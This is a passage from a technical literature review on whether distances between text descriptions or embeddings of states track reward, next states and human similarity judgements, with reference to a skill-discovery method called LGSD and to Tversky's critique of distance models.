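| embedding-gemma-300m | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

MiniLM, a small model whose vectors have only 384 components, had the lowest error overall. The first three models in the table had identical errors, to two decimal places, in every environment except the one with blocks, so MiniLM's narrow lead over the other two comes entirely from that environment. Shen and colleagues write that the paraphrase test "strictly correlates" with performance, but the model that did best on the test did not have the lowest error. The results do show that a larger model can be clearly worse. MiniLM did no better than chance on the number tests by Deng and colleagues, but this weakness matters less here because most of the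 attributes are words.

The scores also seem to help agents choose actions. Shen and colleagues added them to an agent that reasons in text before each step. For a few candidate actions, the program predicted the next state and calculated how much closer that state would be to the goal. The agent's success rate rose from 34 to 56 per cent on household tasks, from 85 to 93 per cent on stacking blocks and from 23 to 35 per cent on science experiments. But the agent also received a shortlist of sensible actions and a penalty for repeating itself, so the scores may account for only part of the improvement.

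### Sharing returns between similar states

Training can also use text similarity to choose which states to compare. Fang and colleagues judge an action against a weighted average of returns from similar states, in which a state with similarity 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one with similarity 0.5. This weighting can improve on a plain average only if states with similar text tend to have similar returns.

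Success at online shopping also rose, from 62.3 to 67.1 per cent with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, success on household tasks rose from 89.5 to 94.5 per cent. The smaller model's success rose from 70.6 to 89.5 per cent on household tasks that involve cooling an object, but fell slightly on three of the six types of household task.

These gains are indirect evidence about the distance. The average return is a baseline that reduces noise in training, and even a rough baseline can do that. Performance also stayed high when Fang and colleagues varied how sharply the weights favour similar states, so the method doesn't seem to need very accurate distances. A more direct check would correlate the similarity of two states with the difference in their returns, using the same runs.

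Xu and colleagues rely on similarity more heavily, because their method, SCPO, uses it to give extra reward to steps in failed attempts. SCPO takes the longest successful attempt at the task as a reference. A step that closely matches a point in the reference earns credit only if that point is further along than every match already credited.

They added this ordering rule because an agent that wanders or retries an action can match the reference many times without getting any further. Without the rule, success fell from 93.7 to 90.1 per cent on the household tasks, and from 88.6 to 66.5 per cent on tasks where the agent has to examine an object under a lamp. These are averages of three runs that varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the drops fit the idea that an agent can come close to a successful step without making progress.

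Even with the rule, Xu and colleagues warn that "local semantic credit is not causal verification". A step may resemble part of a successful attempt but be useless or harmful where it occurs. For example, opening the fridge matches a successful attempt at cooling an apple, even if the agent is holding a potato. SCPO limits the damage by leaving the overall verdict of success or failure unchanged, so training could improve even if a fair number of the matches were wrong.

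Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Episodic Control*, tested more directly how text distance relates to good decisions. Their agent, AEC, moves through small grid worlds described in text. A language model rewrites each state to emphasize what matters for the task, and a sentence-embedding model turns the result into a vector. At important moments, AEC looks up the most similar state in its memory and repeats the action that led to the highest return there.

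The researchers randomly sampled 300 states, 100 for each of three best actions they had identified by hand, and checked whether similar states shared a best action. A state's nearest neighbour shared its best action more than 95 per cent of the time, and its ten nearest neighbours did so more than 92 per cent of the time. Random neighbours would do so about a third of the time. AEC also performed better with rewritten states in memory than with the original text, succeeding 83 per cent of the time rather than 49 per cent on one task, and 52 per cent rather than 30 per cent on another.

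This is good evidence that text distance can track which action is best, at least among three options. It doesn't show that the distance tracks value, because a robot one step from its target and a robot ten steps away may both need to go forward. The language model could also use the task to decide what to include when it rewrote the states, mentioning the key and leaving out the furniture, but skill discovery provides no task to guide that choice.

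### Predicting the next state from embeddings

A state's prospects depend on what can happen next, so its embedding needs to preserve the facts that determine the effect of an action. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (Shlomi, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether embeddings do this in nine classical planning domains, such as loading cars onto a ferry or delivering packages by truck and plane. The researchers embedded a text description of each state with a fixed language model, then trained a small network to predict the embedding of the next state from the current state and an action. A prediction counted as correct if the true next state was among the five nearest of 128 candidates. Guessing would succeed 3.9 per cent of the time.

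The hit rate was 99.7 per cent on other transitions from the same planning problems, 54.6 per cent on new problems in a familiar domain, and 6.6 per cent on an unfamiliar domain. The 99.7 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because a method that always predicted no change scored 73.7 per cent on three domains.

Shlomi and colleagues then kept the network and varied the representation of the text. On new problems in three domains, the results were:

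| Representation of the state | Hit rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Current state, no change predicted | 36.5 |
| Embedding from a 70-billion-parameter language model | 56.8 |
| Word counts | 79.1 |
| Counts of three- to five-character strings | 79.4 |
| Separate facts, with a rule learned for each action | 99.8 |

The embeddings did worse than simple counts of words or characters, which suggests that the embedding is the main weakness. With one embedding model, the cosine distance between two consecutive states was only 0.001 to 0.003. Listing the facts of a state in a different order moved its embedding 1.13 times as far as an action did.

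One reason is that each text repeated the planning problem and the goal, which don't change between states. LGSD's one-sentence descriptions avoid most of this repetition. In two domains with long texts, the all-mpnet-base-v2 model scored close to zero, probably because it cuts off input after 384 tokens and the current state came at the end. States that differ only after the cut-off would have a language distance of zero.

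The trained network's high hit rate on familiar problems shows that the embeddings contain information about the effects of actions. Cosine distance reflects this information poorly, as it did for the numbers Wallace and colleagues studied. The comparison favours word counts, because all the descriptions came from a fixed template and each action changed only a few phrases. Shlomi and colleagues expect embeddings to be more useful with freely worded text, though they have not tested this. But LGSD's descriptions also follow a template, so the comparison is fair for LGSD.

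### Does exploration need the meaning of the text?

Several papers used language to encourage exploration before LGSD did. ELLM, the method in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, rewards an agent for matching goals suggested by a language model. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022), Mu and colleagues used hand-written annotations to help agents explore two-dimensional worlds. In *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (2022), Tam, Roy and colleagues used language to help agents explore three-dimensional worlds and also tested why it helps.

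One of their agents earns reward when the embedding of the current caption is far from those of earlier captions in the same episode. In a simulated city, it covered up to three times as much ground as an agent that measured novelty with visual features. A person might give the same caption to many views of one object, so an agent that seeks new captions has less reason to keep looking at the object from different angles.

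Captions could help merely by sorting many images into fewer groups. To test this, Tam and colleagues trained two agents, one with true captions and one with shuffled captions, and rewarded each for finding scenes whose captions a neural network predicted poorly. Each shuffled caption appeared about as often as before, but the images it labelled now shared similar random visual features and might show quite different things. The agent with true captions learned faster. The other agent still beat a purely visual method at lifting objects, but it failed at the harder tasks of putting an object in a particular place and finding a hidden one.

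So having fewer groups helps with an easy task, but on harder tasks it matters which states share a caption. This supports using carefully written descriptions, but it does not show that the distances between descriptions matter, because neither agent in the shuffling experiment used those distances.

In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao and colleagues (2021) trained agents without those distances on text adventures such as Zork I, where a player types commands like "move rug". They replaced every observation and action with a hash, a code computed from the exact characters that reveals nothing about the meaning, so the codes for "open the door" and "open the gate" are no more alike than those for any other two texts. On almost all the games, these agents matched or outscored agents that read the words. Agents scored lower when given only the name of their location, so they still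 needed to tell states apart.

*Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022), however, reports that performance dropped sharply when agents had no text encoder and received an arbitrary label for each game state. It argues that meaning helps an agent estimate the value of states similar to ones it has seen, and guides its exploration.

The two results are compatible. If the same observation appears in two different game states, its hash is the same in both, so the agent can reuse what it learned. Giving each state a separate label prevents this. The drop could therefore come partly from losing exact repetitions of text, not only from losing similarities between different texts.

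Whether graded similarity helps probably depends on how often states recur. In experiments by Shlomi and colleagues, a lookup table with a separate entry for every state was useless on new problems, where embeddings did much better than chance. LGSD trains in a single environment with states rounded into cells, and the agent visits many of these cells repeatedly. An agent with a random code for each description might therefore do about as well, which is another reason to run that control.

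### Adding the future to a text distance

A language distance compares two states as they are now, while a bisimulation distance also takes account of where they lead. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, combine the two ideas to measure whether an agent behaves the same way each time it faces the same situation. They replace the difference in reward with a difference between the texts of two actions:

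U(s,s′) = E[d(a,a′)] + γ E[U(s₁,s₁′)].

Here a and a′ are the actions the agent takes in s and s′, and s₁ and s₁′ are the states that follow. The distance d is 0 if a language model judges that the two actions imply each other, 1 if it judges that they contradict each other, and 0.5 otherwise.

The distance from a state to itself can be positive, so U is not a pseudometric. Suppose an agent in state s picks one of two contradictory actions at random and then behaves consistently. Two runs from s disagree half the time, so U(s,s) is 0.5. Abichandani and colleagues use this self-distance to measure inconsistency and train a network to estimate it from an embedding of the conversation so far.

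After agents were fine-tuned to reduce their self-distance, their progress varied less between runs in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. Inconsistency measured by directly comparing the agents' actions fell from 0.672 to 0.317 on one benchmark and hardly changed on the other. In one task, the agent failed more often after training, and its average progress dropped from 0.375 to 0.125. An agent that always fails in the same way has a self-distance of zero, so self-distance does not follow reward, even though its formula comes from a measure that does.

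The same construction suggests a way to improve a language distance. In the bisimulation formula, one could replace the difference in reward with d_lang, the distance between the descriptions of the two states. None of these papers tries this, but the locked room shows what would happen. Suppose the two descriptions of the key are 0.02 apart. If the robot tries to pick up the key, unlock the door and leave, it succeeds in one case and stays where it was in the other. The descriptions might then be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 apart after each step. With γ at 0.9, the new distance is at least

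0.02 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.2 + 0.729 × 0.5 ≈ 0.64,

which reflects the difference in prospects much better than 0.02 does.

The result would be worse for the rooms with different furniture. If their descriptions are 0.3 apart, that difference counts again at every step the robot stays inside. The formula takes the largest difference over all actions, including staying there forever, so the total is 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, even though the furniture doesn't affect the reward.

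Comparing actions, as Abichandani and colleagues do, would avoid this. A competent robot would unlock the door in both furnished rooms, so the distance between them would be close to zero. It would act differently depending on which side of the door the key was on, so the distance between those two states would be larger. But the method needs an agent that already knows how to leave the room, and an agent still discovering skills hasn't learned this yet.

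## Whether description distances match human judgements of similarity

Rho and colleagues claim that large language models judge the significance of behaviour much as people do, but they did not test this claim with people. Psychologists have long measured how similar things seem to people, and several recent studies compare those measurements with distances between descriptions. These studies used photographs, sound recordings, videos and abstract shapes, so they are only indirect evidence about robot states.

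### Measuring agreement with people

The simplest method is to show people two items at a time and ask how similar they are, for example on a scale from 0 to 6. This takes many ratings, since 100 items form 4,950 pairs. A faster method is to have each person drag pictures around a screen until similar ones lie close together. A program then measures the distance between each pair.

Representational similarity analysis takes the distances that people gave to all the pairs, takes the model's distances for the same pairs, and correlates the two lists. Researchers often use Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rank order of the distances. If there are no ties, it is

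ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's rank in one list and its rank in the other. The numbers below are invented. They compare four states of the arm and cube: the arm folded, the arm outstretched, the cube just nudged, and the cube on the floor.

| Pair of states | How different people find them (0–10) | Language distance |
|---|---|---|
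| Arm folded, arm outstretched | 1 | 0.05 |
| Arm folded, cube nudged | 3 | 0.52 |
| Arm outstretched, cube nudged | 4 | 0.50 |
| Cube nudged, cube on the floor | 7 | 0.30 |
| Arm outstretched, cube on the floor | 8 | 0.58 |
| Arm folded, cube on the floor | 9 | 0.60 |

The ranks of two of the six pairs differ by two places between the two lists, so Σd² is 8 and ρ is 1 − 48/210, or 0.77. That would be a high score in the studies described below. But the language distance ranks the nudge as a bigger change than the fall that follows it, which could happen if the sentence template switched when the cube first moved. The correlation also ignores the sizes of the distances, which LGSD uses as limits.

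People disagree about similarity, so no model can match all of them perfectly. Researchers use this disagreement to estimate the best achievable score, called the noise ceiling. For the lower bound, they correlate each person's distances with the average of everyone else's and take the mean. For the upper bound, they include the person's own distances in the average, which slightly inflates the correlation. A model that reaches the lower bound predicts one person's judgements about as well as the average of the other people's does. If that bound is a correlation of 0.4, a model can reach it and still leave most of the variation in each person's judgements unexplained.

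### Images, sounds and videos

*Words Are All You Need?* (Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues, 2022) compares human similarity ratings for 31,320 pairs of items with distances between descriptions of those items. The items were images of animals, furniture and vegetables (120 of each), 100 recordings of actors speaking with different emotions, and 100 short videos of human activities. People other than the raters described each item on its own, in sentences or short tags. The paper also compares the ratings with distances from 611 neural networks that processed the images, sound or video directly.

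On average, the text-based methods matched human judgements better than the perceptual networks did for all three kinds of item. For videos, the best correlation was 0.74 using tags, compared with 0.65 using a video network. Combining text embeddings with perceptual ones worked better still, so each contained information that the other lacked. No method matched people's judgements as closely as people matched one another's.

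The instructions probably helped the text-based similarities match the human ratings. Marjieh and colleagues asked raters how similar the activities in two videos were, rather than how similar the videos were overall. They also told caption writers to describe all the important activities and leave out unimportant details, so raters and describers attended to the same aspect of each video. In LGSD, the prompt tells the describer what to attend to, but without raters we can't tell whether an onlooker would attend to the same things.

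Captions written by three pretrained models matched human ratings poorly, with an average correlation of only 0.29. GPT-3 did much better when the researchers gave it the tags for two images, together with three rated examples, and asked it for a similarity score. Averaged over four sets of examples, its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's. This is some support for asking a language model directly how different two states are, although people supplied the tags.

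### Better captions and better embeddings

Captioning models have improved since then. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) used arrangements of 100 photographs by eight people who had also taken part in a brain-imaging study. For each photograph, they took one caption from a crowdworker and one from each of five vision-language models, which they had asked for a factual description of at most two sentences. They embedded all six captions with five language models: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3.1, and two that had been trained extensively to compare texts, Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding.

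The two text embedders gave the best results. Their distances between captions from Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL matched people's arrangements better than any image features tested, including features from networks trained on image-caption pairs. The match for Pixtral's captions embedded with Qwen3 came close to the lower bound of the noise ceiling.

With Qwen3, every type of machine caption also did better than the crowdworkers' captions. Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL wrote about 30 words per image and the crowdworkers about 11, but length can't fully explain the gap, because captions from the model Phi-4 were as short as the crowdworkers' and still did better. Bavaresco and colleagues suspect that fluency matters too. When they used captions to predict brain activity in a parallel test, averaging the embeddings of five human captions per image worked about as well as using a single machine caption.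 One caption evidently contains a good deal of noise, and LGSD has only one description for each state.

These results are much better than the 0.29 from 2022, but the two studies are hard to compare. Marjieh and colleagues compared animals with animals and vegetables with vegetables, while the 2026 study used photographs of varied scenes. The newer study's correlations are also still modest, with an estimate of 0.21 for the crowdworkers' captions embedded with Qwen3.

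The comparison with the ceiling is somewhat generous because of how the layer was chosen. A language model computes a new set of vectors at each layer, and Bavaresco and colleagues reported results from the layer that best matched each person. Choosing a layer and scoring it on the same judgements inflates the score, and tends to inflate it more when there are more layers to choose from. The text embedders have dozens of layers, while the researchers sampled one of their two types of image network at only about half a dozen depths. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so the effect may be small, but the text embedders' lead over image features could be small too. Choosing the layer from seven people's arrangements and testing it on the eighth person's would remove the problem.

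Agreement with human judgements was highest in the middle-to-late layers and lower at the end of the network. This also matters for LGSD, because programs ordinarily use an embedding model's final output, where agreement will probably be somewhat lower than the published scores.

### Comparing descriptions with descriptions

Studies of captioned images test the caption and the embedding together. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) tested embeddings separately, using people's written descriptions of tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes. They showed 31 people two pairs of descriptions at a time and asked which pair was closer in meaning, or whether the pairs were equally similar.

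OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 matched human judgements in 83.6 per cent of 1,447 comparisons. Sentence-BERT, an early model from the family that Rho and colleagues cite, matched them in 66.1 per cent. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on tangrams matched them in 64.8 per cent. This looks like strong evidence that the choice of embedding model matters.

Much of the gap may come from the scoring, however. When people answered "equally similar", Ji and colleagues counted a model as correct if its two cosine similarities differed by less than 0.1. A model whose similarities all fall in a narrow range will pass this test almost every time, whatever the texts mean. Cao's comparison of ten embedding models showed that this range differs greatly between models.

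Ji and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicted people's answers from the difference between the two similarities. They fitted it separately for each embedding model, which allowed for differences in scale. Ada-002 still came first, but by their figures the probability it gave to people's actual answers was on average less than half a per cent higher than Sentence-BERT's. The two models may therefore order pairs of descriptions about equally well and differ mainly in scale. Nearly all the comparisons had only one human vote, so there is no noise ceiling to show how much better either model could have done.

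### From varied scenes to neighbouring robot states

Distance measures match human judgements more easily when the items differ a lot. Almost any measure will put two photographs of trains closer together than a photograph of a train and one of a kitchen. LGSD, however, applies its distance to consecutive states, between which the cube may have moved by only millimetres.

An earlier paper, *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2022), shows how much the choice of items matters. It used six sets of 120 images: five each came from a single category, such as fruits, and the sixth contained various objects. People wrote about 15 descriptions of each image, and the researchers embedded the descriptions with BERT. The table gives the share of the variation in human ratings that each method explained, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

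| Method | Fruits | Vegetables | Automobiles | Various objects | Mean of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label or different label | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| BERT, plain cosine | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Image network, plain cosine | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| BERT, reweighted, tested on new images | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

With plain cosine similarity, the descriptions explained 36 per cent of the variation in human similarity judgements for various objects but only 9 per cent for fruits, and two states of the same arm and cube are more alike than two fruits.

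The first row is close to the random-codes control proposed earlier for LGSD. It gives two images the highest similarity if they have the same label and the lowest if they don't, so a leopard is no more similar to a tiger than to a horse. On average, this crude rule fitted human ratings better than the plain BERT distances did. BERT wasn't trained specifically to compare sentences, so a modern text embedder would probably beat the rule. Still, the result shows that a distance can match human ratings fairly well even if it reflects only whether the label has changed.

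The last row shows a possible improvement. The researchers used some of the human ratings to learn a weight for each component of the embedding, then tested the weights on held-back images. This doubled the average share explained, from 0.23 to 0.46. LGSD's embeddings could be weighted the same way if people rated a few hundred pairs of states. Marjieh and colleagues' larger study found that such weights often helped with captions but were unreliable for other kinds of embedding.

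A correlation over all pairs is also weak evidence about the pairs LGSD uses, which are consecutive states. An episode of 100 states has 4,950 pairs, and only 99 of them, or 2 per cent, are consecutive. A language distance could rank those 99 pairs at random and still correlate well with human judgements overall, provided it placed the beginning of the episode far from the end. This could plausibly happen because embedding models handle numbers poorly and consecutive descriptions often differ in a single digit.

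The obvious way to check whether description distances match human judgements is to collect human similarity ratings of robot states, but nobody seems to have published any. The nearest study is *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which concerns whole movements of a simulated robot arm rather than single states. Ten people each saw 100 sets of three movements and picked the two most similar in each set. The researchers trained a network to place each chosen pair close together and the third movement farther away. The trained network predicted the features that mattered, the arm's distance from the table and from a laptop, about twice as well as an untrained network.

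Participants in *SIRL* knew what to look for because the researchers had described the two features to them. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they "almost 'engineered'" how people saw the task. Even so, some participants found it hard to weigh one feature against the other, and some judged the same movements differently from another viewpoint. The study used no text descriptions or text embeddings, so it can't show whether a language distance would have matched the participants' judgements.

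*Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (2018) defines similarity by rules that a designer can write down, not by ratings of how similar two states look. It treats two state-action pairs as similar if they are mirror images or rotations of each other, or if the actions have similar effects, as when Mario walks right or runs right. The ratings of FoG's humanoid don't measure similarity between states either, because they concerned how twisted a posture was.

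A suitable experiment would be small, but it would need consecutive states as well as distant ones, and some raters who had not been told the task. It should also include the plain-numbers control, since description distances and plain-number distances would probably both match people's judgement that a long push is a bigger change than a short one.

### Where people see one event end and another begin

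LGSD measures change from one moment to the next, so studies of how people divide experience into events may be more relevant than studies of still images. In a typical experiment, participants press a key whenever one meaningful unit seems to end and another to begin. People differ in how many boundaries they mark, but many boundaries fall in the same places.

Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, asked GPT-3 to copy out three stories and start a new line at each new event. They compared its boundaries with a consensus, the moments when key presses from many listeners clustered. On average, GPT-3's boundaries were closer to the consensus than an individual listener's.

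GPT-3 divided the shortest story into 23 events, and the human consensus had 19 or 20. In the two longer stories, GPT-3 marked 88 and 139 events, while the consensus had 43 and 30. The consensus keeps only the places where many people agree, so individuals also tend to mark more events than it contains. Different listeners marked each quarter of the story with 43 consensus events, and the averages for the quarters add up to about 122. But in the story with 30 consensus events, GPT-3 marked more than any of the ten listeners, whose highest count was 133.

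GPT-4 did better in Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025), *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments*. Twenty people read three passages from a memoir and marked the boundaries between large events, and the researchers ran GPT-4 twenty times on the same passages. At low temperatures, GPT-4's boundaries matched the readers' boundaries better than two groups of readers matched each other. Those of the open-weight model LLaMA 3.0 did not.

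One measure used by Panela and colleagues favours a model that marks the same few places every time. It divides the number of boundaries that two groups share by the number in whichever group has fewer. Suppose two groups of readers mark 40 places each and share 25, which gives 63 per cent. If GPT-4 marks only 15 places, all among one group's 40, it scores 100 per cent. A second measure, based on correlations, also favoured GPT-4, so the result doesn't depend entirely on this bias. In a follow-up, eleven new readers were confident that GPT-4's boundaries were real, but they did not confidently reject marks that the researchers had placed in the middle of an event.

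Results are more mixed for video than for stories, which are already in words and whose writers have chosen what to mention. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LVLM Perceive Event Boundaries Like a Human?*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the event boundaries that people had marked in short clips. Of the boundaries it reported, 85 per cent matched a human one, but it found only 55 per cent of those that people had marked. *MEV* (2026) likewise reports that vision-language models without special training tend to merge several actions into one broad event, where people divide them more finely.

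Kang and colleagues found more of the boundaries with a simple method based on distances. They embedded frames from each clip and looked for moments when the frames just before were similar to each other, and the frames just after were similar to each other, but the two groups differed. This method found 75 per cent of the boundaries people had marked, though a larger share of the boundaries it reported were false. When Gemini refined the list, the share found rose to 81 per cent.

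Gemini was also better at judging a boundary than at finding one. In a test on long recordings from wearable cameras, ten people and Gemini each decided whether 100 proposed boundaries were real. Gemini agreed with the majority about as well as individual people did, and when it disagreed, it was mostly on cases where the people also disagreed with each other.

These results are somewhat encouraging for LGSD, because they show that distances between embeddings can help locate the moments when people see a change. But the successful method used image embeddings and compared several frames on each side of a moment. LGSD compares one state with the next, so it would register a gradual change only as a series of small steps.

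The same approach would directly test the language distance. Researchers could show people recordings of the arm, have them press a key whenever something meaningful happens, and check whether d_lang is larger at those moments. When the cube slides across the table, most viewers would probably press the key as it starts to move and perhaps again when it stops. If so, d_lang would agree with viewers at the first contact, where the template changes, but it would also rise at every border between cells.

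### Tversky's objections to a single distance

Amos Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977) challenges the idea that any distance can represent human similarity judgements. Distances are symmetric, but Tversky found that people's judgements often are not. Most participants preferred the statement "North Korea is similar to China" to "China is similar to North Korea". Tversky also doubted that people's judgements obey the triangle inequality. Jamaica resembles Cuba because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba resembled the Soviet Union in its politics, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union had little in common.

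Tversky proposed comparing lists of features instead. If A and B are the features of items a and b, the similarity of a to b is

s(a,b) = θ f(A∩B) − α f(A−B) − β f(B−A).

The function f measures how prominent a set of features is. The first term covers the features both items have, the second those only a has, and the third those only b has. The weights θ, α and β are positive or zero, and the judgement is asymmetric when α and β differ. Participants know more about China than about North Korea, so suppose f is 5 for the features the two countries share, 2 for those only North Korea has, and 10 for those only China has. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 5 − 0.2 = −0.2.

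Similarity judgements also depend on which options people are choosing from. When Tversky asked people which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, they most often chose Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, they most often chose Hungary. Politics stood out in the first set because Poland and Hungary were both communist, while geography stood out in the second because Norway and Sweden are both Nordic. Fixed distances from Austria to each country can't produce both answers.

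Defenders of distances have several replies. Carol Krumhansl (1978) suggested adding a term for how crowded the space is around each item, which allows asymmetry while keeping the underlying distance. Robert Nosofsky, in *Attention, Similarity, and the Identification–Categorization Relationship* (1986), let people's attention stretch some dimensions of the space and shrink others, so each context has its own distance. Lila Gleitman and colleagues (1996) argued that much of the asymmetry comes from sentence structure. "North Korea is similar to China" makes China the standard of comparison, while "North Korea and China are similar" gives both countries the same role.

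In *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference* (2001), Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths treat similarity as a guess about whether a property of one item also belongs to the other. The guess can change when the two items are swapped. Under suitable assumptions, this approach reproduces both Tversky's formula and similarity that declines with distance.

In the replies, distance remains part of the explanation, but one fixed, symmetric distance isn't enough. Most of the agreement studies could not have detected this problem. The distances in any single arrangement of pictures on a flat screen are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality. Marjieh and colleagues collected ratings for unordered pairs and asked how similar "two videos" were, which invites a symmetric answer. A high score in these studies therefore means agreement with judgements from which the method has largely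 removed asymmetry.

Asymmetry may matter little in LGSD, because an observer watching one step of a robot is more likely to ask how much has changed than whether the first state resembles the second. The fact that d_lang violates the triangle inequality doesn't bring it closer to human judgement here, because the violation is unrelated to people switching between criteria such as geography and politics.

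Context is a more serious difficulty, because people's judgements of similarity can also depend on what else they have seen. LGSD's prompt partly plays the role of attention in Nosofsky's account when it switches from the gripper to the cube, but this switch depends only on the current state. Someone who has watched fifty skills that only wave the arm may find a high wave and a low wave quite different, but may lump all the waves together after watching the arm knock over a glass. People's sense of which skills differ could change in this way as the agent acquires new skills, while the distances between LGSD's cached descriptions stay the same.
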